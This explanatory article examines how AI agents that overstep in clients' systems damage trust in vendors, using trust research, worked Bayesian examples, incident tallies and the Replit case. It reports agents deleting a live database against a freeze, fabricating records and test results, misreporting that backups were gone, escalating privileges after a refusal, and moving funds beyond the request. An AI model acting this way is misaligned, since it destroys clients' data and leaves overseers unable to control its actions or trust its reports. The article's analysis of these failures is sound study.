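# How AI agents that overstep in a client's systems damage trust in the vendor, and what repairs it

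## What does a client trust when it lets a vendor's AI agent into its systems?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks in software by running commands, editing files and changing records. Many companies buy agents from a vendor instead of building their own, and give these agents access to systems that hold their code, accounts or customers' data. Occasionally an agent does something the company did not authorise, breaking a limit that was either written down or plain from the purpose of the task. Such an overstep can lose the company time and money, and can change what it thinks of the vendor and whether it will let the vendor's product back in. Most of the concepts that apply to trust in this situation come from research on buyers and suppliers, which dates back to at least the early 1980s and has nearly always studied relationships where people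 do the work on both sides.

In an invented example, a firm of thirty people sells booking software to physiotherapy clinics. Its database has filled up with duplicate appointments, so the firm subscribes to a coding agent and asks it to write a clean-up routine. The engineer in charge tells the agent to work on a test copy and leave the live database alone, but the password she gives it gives access to both.

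The booking firm is the client, because the agent works in its systems. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent under a contract. The vendor rents the language model inside its product from a developer that has no dealings with the client. The client separately pays an infrastructure host to run the machines that hold the live database and its backups. The client's own customers are clinics, which have never heard of the vendor but whose Monday appointments are in the live database.

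The chain can be shorter, for instance when a model developer sells an agent directly and is also the vendor. But if the agent in this example deletes the live records, several companies have contributed. The developer's model produced the command, the vendor's software passed it on, the host's machines carried it out, and the client's own engineer supplied the password. The clinics had no part in the deletion, but they have patients waiting. The contracts between the parties largely determine who pays, but not what or whom the client had trusted.

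### Willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is the usual starting point. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, and it holds whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other.

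The booking firm's live database is vulnerable, and the firm expects the agent to stay in the test copy. The part about control matters most here, because a client needs trust only for what the permissions allow. If the engineer had issued a password that opened only the test copy, the client would not have needed to trust anybody to keep the agent out of the live database.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence. A party may cooperate without trust because it has no alternative, or because controls would punish the other party for misconduct. A client that keeps using an agent after an incident may just have no other option. Predictability is not enough for trust either, since an agent that wiped every database it connected to would be predictable, but a client would have no reason to trust it. Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist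 Niklas Luhmann in describing confidence as a state in which a person never considers the alternatives. By this definition, if the engineer did not notice that the password opened both databases, the client never trusted the vendor with the live one, because it had not considered the question.

In their model, three perceived qualities make a party worth trusting. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a vendor may deserve trust with code but not with medical records. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting party for reasons other than profit; their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, and one sign of it is that a party's actions match its words. A company that consistently pursued profit at any cost could still lack integrity in this sense, because the trusting party might not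 accept that principle. Trust also depends on the trusting party's general inclination to trust, which matters before it knows anything about the other party.

Research on firms usually works with two qualities, competence and integrity, instead of three. Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2018) explain in a note to *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* that they fold benevolence into integrity because it implies a personal attachment, which fits dealings between companies less well. Competence-based trust is then an expectation that a partner has the skills, experience and reliability to meet its obligations, while integrity-based trust rests on the partner's motives, honesty and character. A competence violation suggests that the other party lacks the skill to do the job, and an integrity violation suggests that it does not keep to acceptable principles.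 This two-part scheme has no separate place for a vendor that is honest but leaves the client to rebuild its database alone.

Integrity-based trust seems to be worth more than competence-based trust. Connelly and colleagues pooled 150 samples covering 37,366 organisations in business relationships and examined transaction costs, which are what firms spend on negotiating with each other, monitoring each other and settling disputes. Once a relationship was running, integrity-based trust cut these costs about ten times as effectively as competence-based trust (the standardised coefficients were −0.51 and −0.05). On a $100 million contract, they estimate that a rise of one standard deviation saves $1.72 million for integrity-based trust and $170,000 for competence-based trust. The dollar figures are rough because they apply scales from three individual studies to the pooled result. Some of the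 questionnaires also mixed the two kinds of trust, which made them hard to classify, and the researchers concede that causality remains a concern. Still, the gap is wide enough to be a reason to ask, after any overstep, which kind of trust the client has lost.

### How one company comes to trust another

In their review *Interorganizational Trust*, Zaheer and Harris (2006) warn against treating a company's trust as though it were one person's trust in another. They start from a definition of trust between organisations as the extent to which the members of one share a trusting orientation towards the other. For the booking firm, that is roughly what the engineers, the manager who signed the contract and whoever answers the clinics' calls expect of the vendor.

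The client can base part of that expectation on the vendor's incentives. A vendor that expects years of subscription fees has more to lose than gain from misconduct. Zaheer and Harris connect this reasoning to Robert Axelrod's work in game theory, where the prospect of dealing again makes cooperation worthwhile if the parties care enough about the future. This reasoning gives a client less reassurance about a vendor that must close sales this quarter to survive.

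The client can also consider its past dealings with the vendor, but a long history doesn't necessarily mean trust. *Unrequited* (Graebner, Lumineau and Fudge Kamal, 2020) cites a growing body of work in which neither the length of a relationship nor the existence of earlier ties reliably predicted trust. Companies also stay together for other reasons, such as switching costs and inertia. Some researchers have nevertheless used the number of past ties between two firms as a measure of trust, on the theory that repeated dealings build it.

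Outside institutions, including law and industry norms, also help a client trust a vendor. A firm of thirty people can't inspect the vendor's code, but it can ask the vendor for a security certificate issued by an auditor who has examined its procedures. It can also expect data-protection law to apply regardless of the vendor's character.

In *Does Trust Matter?*, Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) studied 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing. They found that trust in a person at another firm and trust in the firm itself are related but distinct, and that they play different roles in negotiation and performance. The booking firm's engineer may like and believe the vendor's account manager but think his company careless. The two kinds of trust may also have different origins. Lui and Ngo, whose work Zaheer and Harris review, found that trust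 in a partner's goodwill grows out of personal ties, whereas trust in its competence may come from general reputation.

A vendor may not trust its client as much as the client trusts the vendor. Many studies assume that it does, largely because surveying one company is easier than surveying two. Graebner and colleagues collected the few studies that had surveyed both sides and reported the correlation between their answers, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. John and Reve's 1982 survey of wholesalers and retailers found a correlation of 0.166. Cullen and colleagues studied alliances between Japanese and American firms and found 0.76 and 0.83 for two kinds of trust. Klein and Rai found 0.4 between a logistics provider and its clients, perhaps the closest case to a software vendor with many subscribers. McEvily, Zaheer and Fudge Kamal found 0.351 between firms and 0.012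 between the individuals who represented them. The spread is hard to explain because the studies asked different questions about different kinds of relationship, but it shows that researchers can't assume trust is symmetric.

In one case from that review, a large pharmaceutical company hired a key scientist away from its small biotechnology partner, believing this was better than having him leave the alliance altogether. The partner's leaders saw the hire as a deliberate breach of trust. A vendor and a client can disagree in the same way about an overstep, which the vendor may see as a fault it has already fixed and the client as a broken promise.

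The same doubt applies to the tenfold advantage of integrity. Graebner and colleagues point out that integrity-based trust might be mutual more often than competence-based trust. If mutual trust is what lowers costs, the advantage attributed to integrity would come from the trust being mutual. Checking this requires data from both sides.

### Contracts and handshakes

Companies also manage their exposure to each other, and *Trust violations in buyer–supplier relationships* (Eckerd, Handley and Lumineau, 2021) describes two ways they do it. Contractual governance relies on written terms that both sides regard as legally binding. Relational governance relies on shared norms that the parties settle informally. The literature usually names flexibility, information sharing and solidarity as these norms.

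Most relationships combine contracts and norms. The booking firm's contract might require the vendor to log every command and might cap what the client can recover if something goes wrong. The norms would show if, for instance, the vendor's engineers called to report a fault before the client had found it, or the client accepted a late fix without invoking the contract. A small client that subscribes online on standard terms may have a contract but hardly any relationship with the vendor.

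Researchers have long disagreed about whether written terms support trust or substitute for it. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work that describes legal remedies as weak and impersonal substitutes, while Zaheer and Harris report a study by Poppo and Zenger that links more complex contracts with more trust. Pooled data from Connelly and colleagues suggest that both views may be partly right. Firms spent more on negotiating and drafting at the outset when they trusted a partner's competence, and less when they trusted its integrity. Connelly and colleagues note that this could be a selection effect, because companies may reserve their most complicated deals for highly competent partners. Eckerd and colleagues tested experimentally how well either form of governance protects trust after a breach.

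### When the party inside is software

All of this research assumes that those being trusted are people. Mayer and colleagues apply their definition only to a party that the trusting side perceives as acting by its own will. On a strict reading, the client trusts the vendor and only relies on the agent, as it would on a door lock. But the condition depends on perception, and a client can more easily see a will in a program that plans its own steps and explains them in full sentences than in a lock.

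*Organizational Trust in the Age of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Lumineau, Schilke and Wang, 2023) argues that trust is becoming more impersonal, as trust in digital systems replaces trust between actors. *Redefining Trust in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a summary of that essay by the business school EGADE, asks whether companies must now trust the reliability, functionality and usefulness of machines instead of the integrity, competence and benevolence of individuals.

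Competence translates well enough into a quality of software, because a client can test whether the clean-up routine removes duplicates and keeps genuine repeat visits. Integrity is harder to translate. Reliability is probably the closest machine equivalent, but Mayer and colleagues had already rejected consistency as sufficient for integrity, because a party can be consistently self-serving. Nor can a client find out by testing the software whether the vendor's staff told the truth about the agent's safeguards.

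The usual reasons for trusting a person don't apply well to an agent either. A human contractor who discovers that her password opens the live database could lose her job and reputation if she misuses it. The agent has neither to lose, so the client can weigh only the vendor's incentives. The client also has no employee at the keyboard to get to know, and knowing the vendor's account manager doesn't help its engineers predict what the agent will do when a routine fails at two in the morning.

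When a client lets in a vendor's AI agent, its trust may shift from individual people to the vendor as a whole. Schilke and Lumineau (2023), in *How Organizational Is Interorganizational Trust?*, propose that outsiders direct their trust at a firm more than at individuals in it when its members resemble one another, when they share responsibility for what any of them does, and when the organisation is stable. They wrote about human staff and offered these as propositions still to be tested. If the propositions also apply to agents, the first two conditions favour trust in the firm. Copies of an agent that run on the same model and settings are far more alike than any two employees, and the vendor has no individual culprit to dismiss. Stability is less assured, because a vendor can replace the agent's language model from one week to the next, and the agent's good record may then come from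 a model no longer in use.

An agent's speed makes its misjudgements more damaging. An engineer can watch a contractor work, or at least notice within a few hours that something is odd. An agent can issue dozens of commands before anyone has read the first, so even with a complete log, the client may learn what happened only afterwards. If monitoring comes too late to stop anything, the client has to rely on the limits it set in advance and on trust.

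The more access a client gives an agent, the less protection it gets from access limits. Narrow passwords take work to set up, and an agent that must stop and ask for each new one saves less labour, so the booking firm handed over a password that opened everything. It did so partly because of what the vendor had told it about the agent's safeguards. If the live records disappear, the firm will know within minutes that the safeguards failed, but not whether the vendor had believed they would work.

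## Does an overstep look like incompetence or bad faith?

A client that finds an agent has deleted its live records may conclude that the vendor built a poor product (a competence violation) or that the vendor misled it about the safeguards (an integrity violation). Its conclusion depends largely on whether the agent's actions look like an accident or a lie.

### Four kinds of overstep

An agent can overstep without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already deleted a handful of promotional emails. She loses nothing of value, but she had asked for advice and the agent made the decision for her. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the law of agency, where the most basic duty of anyone who acts for somebody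 else is to stay within the authority granted.

The clearest overstep is an act against an explicit instruction. The booking firm's engineer told the agent to leave the live database alone, so deleting anything in it would be this kind of overstep. Even then, people can disagree about whether the agent disobeyed the instruction or misread it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software despite an explicit order to stand down, after its user had written "continue". The user noticed twelve minutes into the incident and told the agent to stop, which it did. The agent said it had misinterpreted "continue" as permission.

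An agent can also use access it properly holds for a purpose the client never authorised. Suppose the booking firm lets its agent read the clinics' contact details to help match duplicate appointments, and the agent emails the clinics to ask which appointment is correct. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task didn't call for it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. An agent can move money this way too. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data-security company Cyera, cite a user who told a coding agent to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent moved nearly all the available balance, about 1,446 dollar-pegged coins, from one of his wallets to another.

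An agent usually gains access that the client never granted after it meets an obstacle, such as a refused permission or a missing password, and finds another way to finish the task. In some of the cases that Halamish and Tokarev collected, agents took over a developer's higher privileges. In the *Ambient Persuasion* incident, the agent went from changing its own project to changing the whole system, and then attempted operations that require an administrator. A client is likely to see this as worse than a misused password, because the barrier marked the limit. But an agent that responds to errors by trying another route may respond to a refused permission the same way.

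The last kind, misreporting, happens after the work is done or has failed. An agent may report that tests passed when it never ran them, or that a backup doesn't exist when it does. Halamish and Tokarev list 23 cases of what they call silent integrity failure, including invented records that passed for real data and fake test results that hid broken code. Misreporting often accompanies another overstep and changes how the client sees that overstep. A deletion looks like an accident if the agent reports it promptly, but if the agent reports that everything went well, the client has reason to doubt every earlier report too.

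### The letter and the spirit

In *Breaking the letter vs. spirit of the law*, Harmon, Kim and Mayer (2015) found in two experiments that people had more difficulty getting past a breach of a contract's express terms than a breach of the understanding behind them, because they saw the first as more intentional. The effect held across populations, levels of contracting experience and types of contract, and whether the contract was ambiguous or clear, simple or complex.

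This is a little surprising, because a party that keeps to the wording but defeats the purpose might seem more cunning. The law also protects the purpose. MacMahon (2015) describes a general consensus in American law in favour of an implied duty of good faith, with Texas as a rare exception. A likely explanation is that someone who breaks a written term has less room to claim a misunderstanding.

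A client limits what an agent may do through both its contract with the vendor and the instructions it types to the agent. "Leave the live database alone" is as explicit as any contract term, so an agent that ignores it appears to break the letter of the agreement. But the vendor's standard terms may not include a promise that the agent will obey typed instructions. The client would then see a flagrant breach where the vendor's lawyers see none. If the finding of Harmon and colleagues carries over to agents, the client will also react as though somebody had decided to disobey, even though no employee of the vendor knew about the instruction. This is only a prediction, because their experiments concerned contracts.

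Motive also affects how harshly people judge a breach. *Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) cites an earlier experiment in which participants set higher damages for a person who broke a contract to take a better offer than for one who broke it to avoid a loss. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes a related comparison. In one version, a contractor abandons a floor he had agreed to refinish because another job pays more. In the other, a neighbour carelessly causes a gas leak that keeps the contractor out of the house. Participants set higher damages against the contractor, although the harm was the same.

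An agent gains nothing by deleting a database, so a client searching for a motive has to look at the vendor. A vendor that left out a safeguard to release its product sooner would resemble the contractor who took the better-paid job.

### Why one lie outweighs one mistake

In *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979), the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained why people learn more from some acts than from others. People have assumptions, or schemas, about which behaviour goes with which trait. They assume that a skilled person will sometimes do badly, through tiredness or bad luck, but that an unskilled person can't do brilliantly. They therefore treat a success as strong evidence of skill, but a failure as only weak evidence that someone lacks it. They also expect an honest person hardly ever to lie, but a dishonest person to tell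 the truth much of the time, because it is often convenient. As a result, they treat a single lie as strong evidence of dishonesty, but honest behaviour as only weak evidence of honesty.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference. The rates here are invented. Suppose the booking firm is 90% sure that its vendor is competent. A competent vendor's agent fails at a job with probability 0.1, and an incompetent vendor's agent with probability 0.4. After one failure, the probability that the vendor is competent is

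(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.09 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose the firm is also 90% sure that the vendor is honest. An honest vendor gives a false account of an incident with probability 0.01, perhaps because an employee misread a log, and a dishonest one with probability 0.3. After one false account, the probability that the vendor is honest is

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.009 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 0.23.

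The firm started out equally confident in the vendor's competence and honesty. The results differ because an incompetent vendor is only four times as likely to fail as a competent one, whereas a dishonest vendor is thirty times as likely to give a false account as an honest one. A second failed job would leave the firm's belief in the vendor's competence at 0.36, still higher than its belief in the vendor's honesty after one false account. A third would reduce the belief in competence to 0.12, below the belief in honesty.

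Belief in competence would also recover faster than belief in honesty. At the same rates, four successful jobs in a row would bring belief in competence back above 0.9, while belief in honesty would need ten truthful accounts. The vendor's agent may complete four jobs in a morning, but the vendor seldom has to explain an embarrassing incident, so giving ten truthful accounts could take years. These calculations assume an ideally consistent reasoner, and how much trust real clients withdraw has to be measured.

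Before a client can do this sum, it has to decide whether it has seen a failure or a lie. *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair* (2009), by Edward Tomlinson and Roger Mayer, a co-author of the 1995 definition of trust, proposes an account of how people decide. It draws on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's work on how people explain bad outcomes. The injured party asks whether the cause lay with the other party or with circumstances, whether the other party could have controlled it, and whether it is likely to persist. Trust should suffer most when the cause lay with the other party, was controllable and is likely to persist. The account is theoretical, but it fits the booking firm's problem well.

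If the infrastructure host's machines sent a correct command to the wrong database, the cause is outside the vendor, so the vendor should lose little trust. If the agent confused two databases with similar names, the cause is inside the vendor's product, but nobody chose it and the next version may not repeat it. If the vendor's staff knew that the safeguard didn't work and sold the product anyway, they could have prevented the loss, and the client has good reason to expect it to happen again. With an agent, the vendor's control over the cause is the hardest of these factors to judge. A vendor can't dictate each command a language model produces, but it can often decide whether those commands can reach a live database.

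### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who runs SaaStr, a community and events business for software companies, was building an app on Replit. Replit's users describe the software they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes it. Lemkin was posting daily about the experiment. Replit was the vendor, but according to The Stack, its agent ran on two models developed by Anthropic.

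On 17 July, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He had put the project under what he called a code and action freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. On the ninth day of the experiment, the agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

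When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had run a command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty", according to screenshots quoted in heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. It called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and, when asked, rated the severity at 95 out of 100.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, because it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback and it worked. "It turns out Replit was wrong," he wrote in an 18 July post that LatestLY reproduces.

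The agent had also created records for about 4,000 people who did not exist. Accounts differ on how these records relate to the deletion. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, which summarises a report by The Register, connects the fabrication to bugs in the app. SFist (2025) describes fabricated reports and user data as part of an attempt to cover up the deletion. Lemkin then had the agent write an apology letter, which went to the Replit team. He found that it was "full of half truths, too" and left out the worst facts.

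Some observers doubted how serious the loss was. Heise online notes that the app was a demonstration, although the data in it was real and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. The Stack thought "production" overstated what was a quickly made pet project. It also pointed out that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't check how he worded the freeze.

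Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had started over the weekend to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also announced better rollback and a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it touch their code. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit refunded Lemkin and that a spokesperson later blamed "hallucinations", the usual term for language models' false statements.

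Lemkin kept using the product. Mezha dates his return to 19 July, the day before Masad's post, while California Insider reports that he announced it on 22 July. SFist reports that he later praised Replit's "mega improvements". On the website of his company, SaaStr, he described building more than ten production applications in 125 days and presenting the work at Replit. Replit's chief executive and president came to his 2026 conference, and Replit has used SaaStr as a customer case study.

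This is weak evidence of how an ordinary client would behave. Lemkin had a large audience, and his posts about the deletion drew a public reply from the chief executive within days. The booking firm would be unlikely to get such a reply. Lemkin also became publicly associated with the vendor, which gave both sides a reason to present the story as a recovery.

He was willing to build on Replit's platform again, but he no longer trusted the agent's account of what it had done there. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", which he called "as much a feature as a bug", and that in future he would challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. In a post on X he wrote that agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design".

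### Mistake, lie or neither

The Replit deletion can reasonably be seen as incompetence. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, not a lock on the database. Mezha reports that Lemkin complained that Replit didn't separate testing from live environments and had no way to enforce a freeze. A language model that loses track of an instruction may also be wrong about whether a rollback will work. Fortune's account leaves open whether the agent made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

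Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* takes a similar view of a whole class of incidents, in which agents cause harm while trying to help. It also notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes the Replit case under "Rogue Agents". "Helpful" and "rogue" are both guesses about motive. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it launched a product for this problem, Agent Guardian, in 2026.

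Lemkin leaned towards seeing the overstep as bad faith, at least at first. The agent broke an explicit instruction and then gave him false information, and SFist reports that he considered the attempted cover-up worse than the deletion. Reeder and Brewer's theory would predict that ranking. The agent's remark about panic may have nothing to do with what caused the command, even though it sounds like a confession, because a model produces its explanations in the same way as the rest of its text. As The Stack observed in a later article about the case, it is hard to know exactly why language models make the decisions they do.

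An OECD incident entry treats a comparable loss without the false statements as an accident, even though the data represented far more time than Lemkin's. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online community DataTalks.Club, lost two and a half years of website data when Anthropic's coding agent ran destructive commands during a server migration. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, from an incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. The entry mentions no freeze or cover-up.

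Another view is that software has no intentions and so can't act in bad faith. If so, only the vendor's integrity is at stake, and the client should ask what the vendor's people knew and what they said. In the Replit case, the false statements Lemkin complained of came from the agent. Masad conceded the fault within days and did not blame the customer. On this evidence, Replit's staff look careless but honest. Their integrity also depends on whether they knew the agent could reach live data when they offered the platform to non-programmers, which the published accounts don't establish. The speed of the fix suggests that separating the databases had been within Replit's control, which counts against the company in Tomlinson and Mayer's terms.

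Clients may struggle to distinguish an agent's statements from its vendor's, as reporters did. The Slashdot summary says "Replit" told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, and Mezha describes the agent's confession as a message in which the company admits its error. Anyone who reads the story that way will conclude that the company lied. The vendor is partly responsible for the agent's falsehoods in any case, because it chose to sell software that produces them. If it knows that the agent's reports are often wrong but advertises them as reliable, the vendor is making a false statement itself.

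Specialists also mix the readings of incompetence and bad faith. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the institute describing "deception of this severity" targeted at a real person without prompting. But the institute's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including its own decision to disable some safeguards for the test.

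The 0.23 in the worked example assumed that honest vendors almost never give false accounts. But agents may misreport fairly often whoever sells them, in which case an agent's false report is weaker evidence against the vendor. If an honest vendor's agent gave a false report with probability 0.2 and a dishonest vendor's with probability 0.3, one false report would lower the client's belief in the vendor's honesty only from 0.9 to 0.86. The client would have good reason to stop believing the agent but little reason to think the vendor dishonest.

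### How often agents overstep

Real rates for such a calculation are hard to find. A controlled test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks, then ran each task on four language models, at two levels of reasoning effort and with three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best combination did so in 10.5% of runs and the worst in 26.6%.

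More capable agents were not reliably safer. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. Ordinary pressures in the task led to oversteps more often than instructions planted by an attacker (23.5% against 17.6% in matched tasks). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though asking may not be the cause of the difference.

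The rate of one run in five does not apply to routine office work, because Zhang and colleagues built each task around a known overstep and deliberately left the forbidden route open. They also counted only the oversteps they had defined in advance, so they may have missed others. The spread in rates between the combinations is still informative. If a good vendor's agent overstepped at the lowest rate and a bad vendor's at the highest, a single overstep would lower a client's estimate of the probability that the vendor is competent from 0.9 to about 0.78.

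eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the AI Security Institute's 122 test runs. But these were hacking tests under permissive conditions that few clients would allow in their own systems.

Incident counts cover real use but can't give a rate, because the total amount of use is unknown. Halamish and Tokarev used a language model to sort 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Deletion and destruction of code was the largest group, with 65 cases. The main categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents. Cyera, which sells protection against the problem,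 paid for the count. The count can't show whether agents became more dangerous or just more common. It probably also misses many quiet oversteps, because a company can reverse an unauthorised permission change without telling anyone more easily than it can hide a wiped database.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used language models to pick out screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving from about 3.4 million posts on X for *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). After removing duplicates, it had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

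"Scheming" means the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend, but the count also includes cases that were only covert or only against the user's wishes. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score. The researchers instructed their classifier to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, but it is seldom possible to tell from a screenshot whether a false report was a mistake or a deception. They also had no figure for the number of people using agents.

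The AI Security Institute funds the centre's continuing count, the Loss of Control Observatory. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the June figure. The count had already reached 319 in the month to mid-March, so either it fell in between or the method changed. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) notes that the observatory still relies on what users post on X, so an increase in posting can look like an increase in incidents.

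Surveys produce much higher figures, because they ask whether a company has ever seen an overstep. The results depend heavily on the question:

| Who paid | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, which sells AI management software | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 31% overall, 53% in the UK |
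| Cequence Security, a security vendor | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65%, with 29% reporting measurable impact |

The first row comes from *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) and the second from *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). Both surveys' figures are near 30% when the question requires some effect on the business, though they asked different people. A looser definition can produce a much higher figure. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports a figure from ServiceNow, another seller of business software, far above Dataiku's 53% for the UK. All three companies benefit if buyers worry about agents.

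The surveys also count companies rather than tasks, so a firm with one overstep in a million tasks counts the same as a firm with one every day. Respondents can report only the oversteps they noticed, and in the Dataiku survey just 49% of the British officers could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done. The published figures don't distinguish between agents bought from a vendor and agents that companies built themselves.

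Model developers have published little from their logs, which could provide better rates. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 17 September that OpenAI's first reports under a new disclosure framework covered six incidents. Nine days later, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). Some of these may have happened in the developers' own tests rather than in clients' systems.

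## How much trust is lost, and how far does the damage spread?

Three experiments by Eckerd and colleagues come closest to measuring how much trust a client loses after a breach. In each, a supplier let its customer down through either incompetence or dishonesty, and the customer then rated the supplier's competence and integrity. Because customers rated both, the experiments can detect spillover, which is damage to a kind of trust, a product or a firm that the breach did not directly concern.

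None of the suppliers sold an AI agent. The breaches were written scenarios, so nobody lost any money or data. The results are a better guide to how the two kinds of trust change together than to how many points of trust a vendor would lose over a deleted database.

### Three experiments with suppliers

The 422 participants in Study 1 were American graduates with work experience who did paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They imagined being a purchasing manager who buys microchips from a supplier with an excellent record, and rated that supplier on seven-point scales. They then read that the supplier had caused a delay for their own customers, and rated it again. The story had two versions, which differed only in the cause of the delay.

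People who rate a supplier both before and after reading about a failure may guess what the researchers hope to find. The 658 new participants in Study 2 therefore gave only one set of ratings, at the end. A control group among them read only that the supplier's recent performance had matched its past performance.

In Study 3, 218 procurement managers at American manufacturers each chose one of their own suppliers, rated it, and then imagined it committing one of the two violations.

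| Violation | Kind of trust | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence | −1.88 | −2.20 | −0.67 |
| Competence | Integrity | −1.19 | −1.51 | −0.48 |
| Integrity | Competence | −1.91 | −2.04 | −1.13 |
| Integrity | Integrity | −3.49 | −2.61 | −2.02 |

The figures for Studies 1 and 3 are changes from the participants' own earlier ratings. The Study 2 figures are differences from the control group and cover only relationships with little contractual or relational governance, so they are not exactly comparable with the others.

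The largest loss in every study was in integrity trust after an integrity violation, as Reeder and Brewer's theory would predict. In Study 1, this trust fell from 6.10 to 2.61, well below the middle of the scale. All the other losses were also significant. Dishonesty reduced trust in the supplier's competence about as much as incompetence did in the first two studies, and clearly more among the managers (1.13 against 0.67 points).

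The managers withdrew much less trust than the online workers. They may have found it hard to believe that a supplier they knew would behave as described, or years of dealings may have outweighed one imagined incident. After an integrity violation, managers who had seen similar violations more often, from the same supplier or from others, reported losing less trust, as did managers who would have found the supplier harder to replace. Neither pattern appeared after a competence violation.

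These correlations have more than one explanation. A manager who expects some dishonesty has less trust to lose when it happens, while one who can't easily leave may prefer not to think badly of the supplier. If the first explanation also holds for AI agents, an overstep will damage trust in the vendor less as clients get used to agents.

### Why a mistake can make a firm look dishonest

Earlier research on individuals had suggested that incompetence damages trust only narrowly. For example, people wouldn't suspect a colleague who made mistakes in a spreadsheet of lying.

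Eckerd and colleagues argue that a firm gets less benefit of the doubt because many people handle its work. If a supplier orders defective materials, a buyer may reason that several people, perhaps in several departments, let it happen, and that the supplier's own checks failed or somebody bypassed them. The error then looks more like a decision to spend too little on doing the job properly than a slip. The buyer may also suspect that the supplier exaggerated its abilities to win the contract. A good record can make this worse, because a supplier that has shown it can do the work seems to have stopped trying.

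In the booking firm's case, the agent might delete the live records in a second, but the vendor's staff would have had months to decide what it could reach, test it and write the claims about its safeguards. A client that considers this preparation has reason to ask what the salesperson knew. But no employee approved the command itself, so a client that thinks only about the command may treat the deletion like one person's isolated mistake. The supplier experiments can't show which view clients would take.

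They also didn't test the explanation, because no version of the story had an individual offender to compare with the firm. Another possible explanation is that annoyed customers rate a supplier lower on everything. In Study 1, ratings of competence and integrity correlated at 0.80 before the violation, which suggests that participants barely distinguished between them. However, further statistical checks supported treating the two as distinct, and participants who read about dishonesty lowered their integrity ratings far more than their competence ratings.

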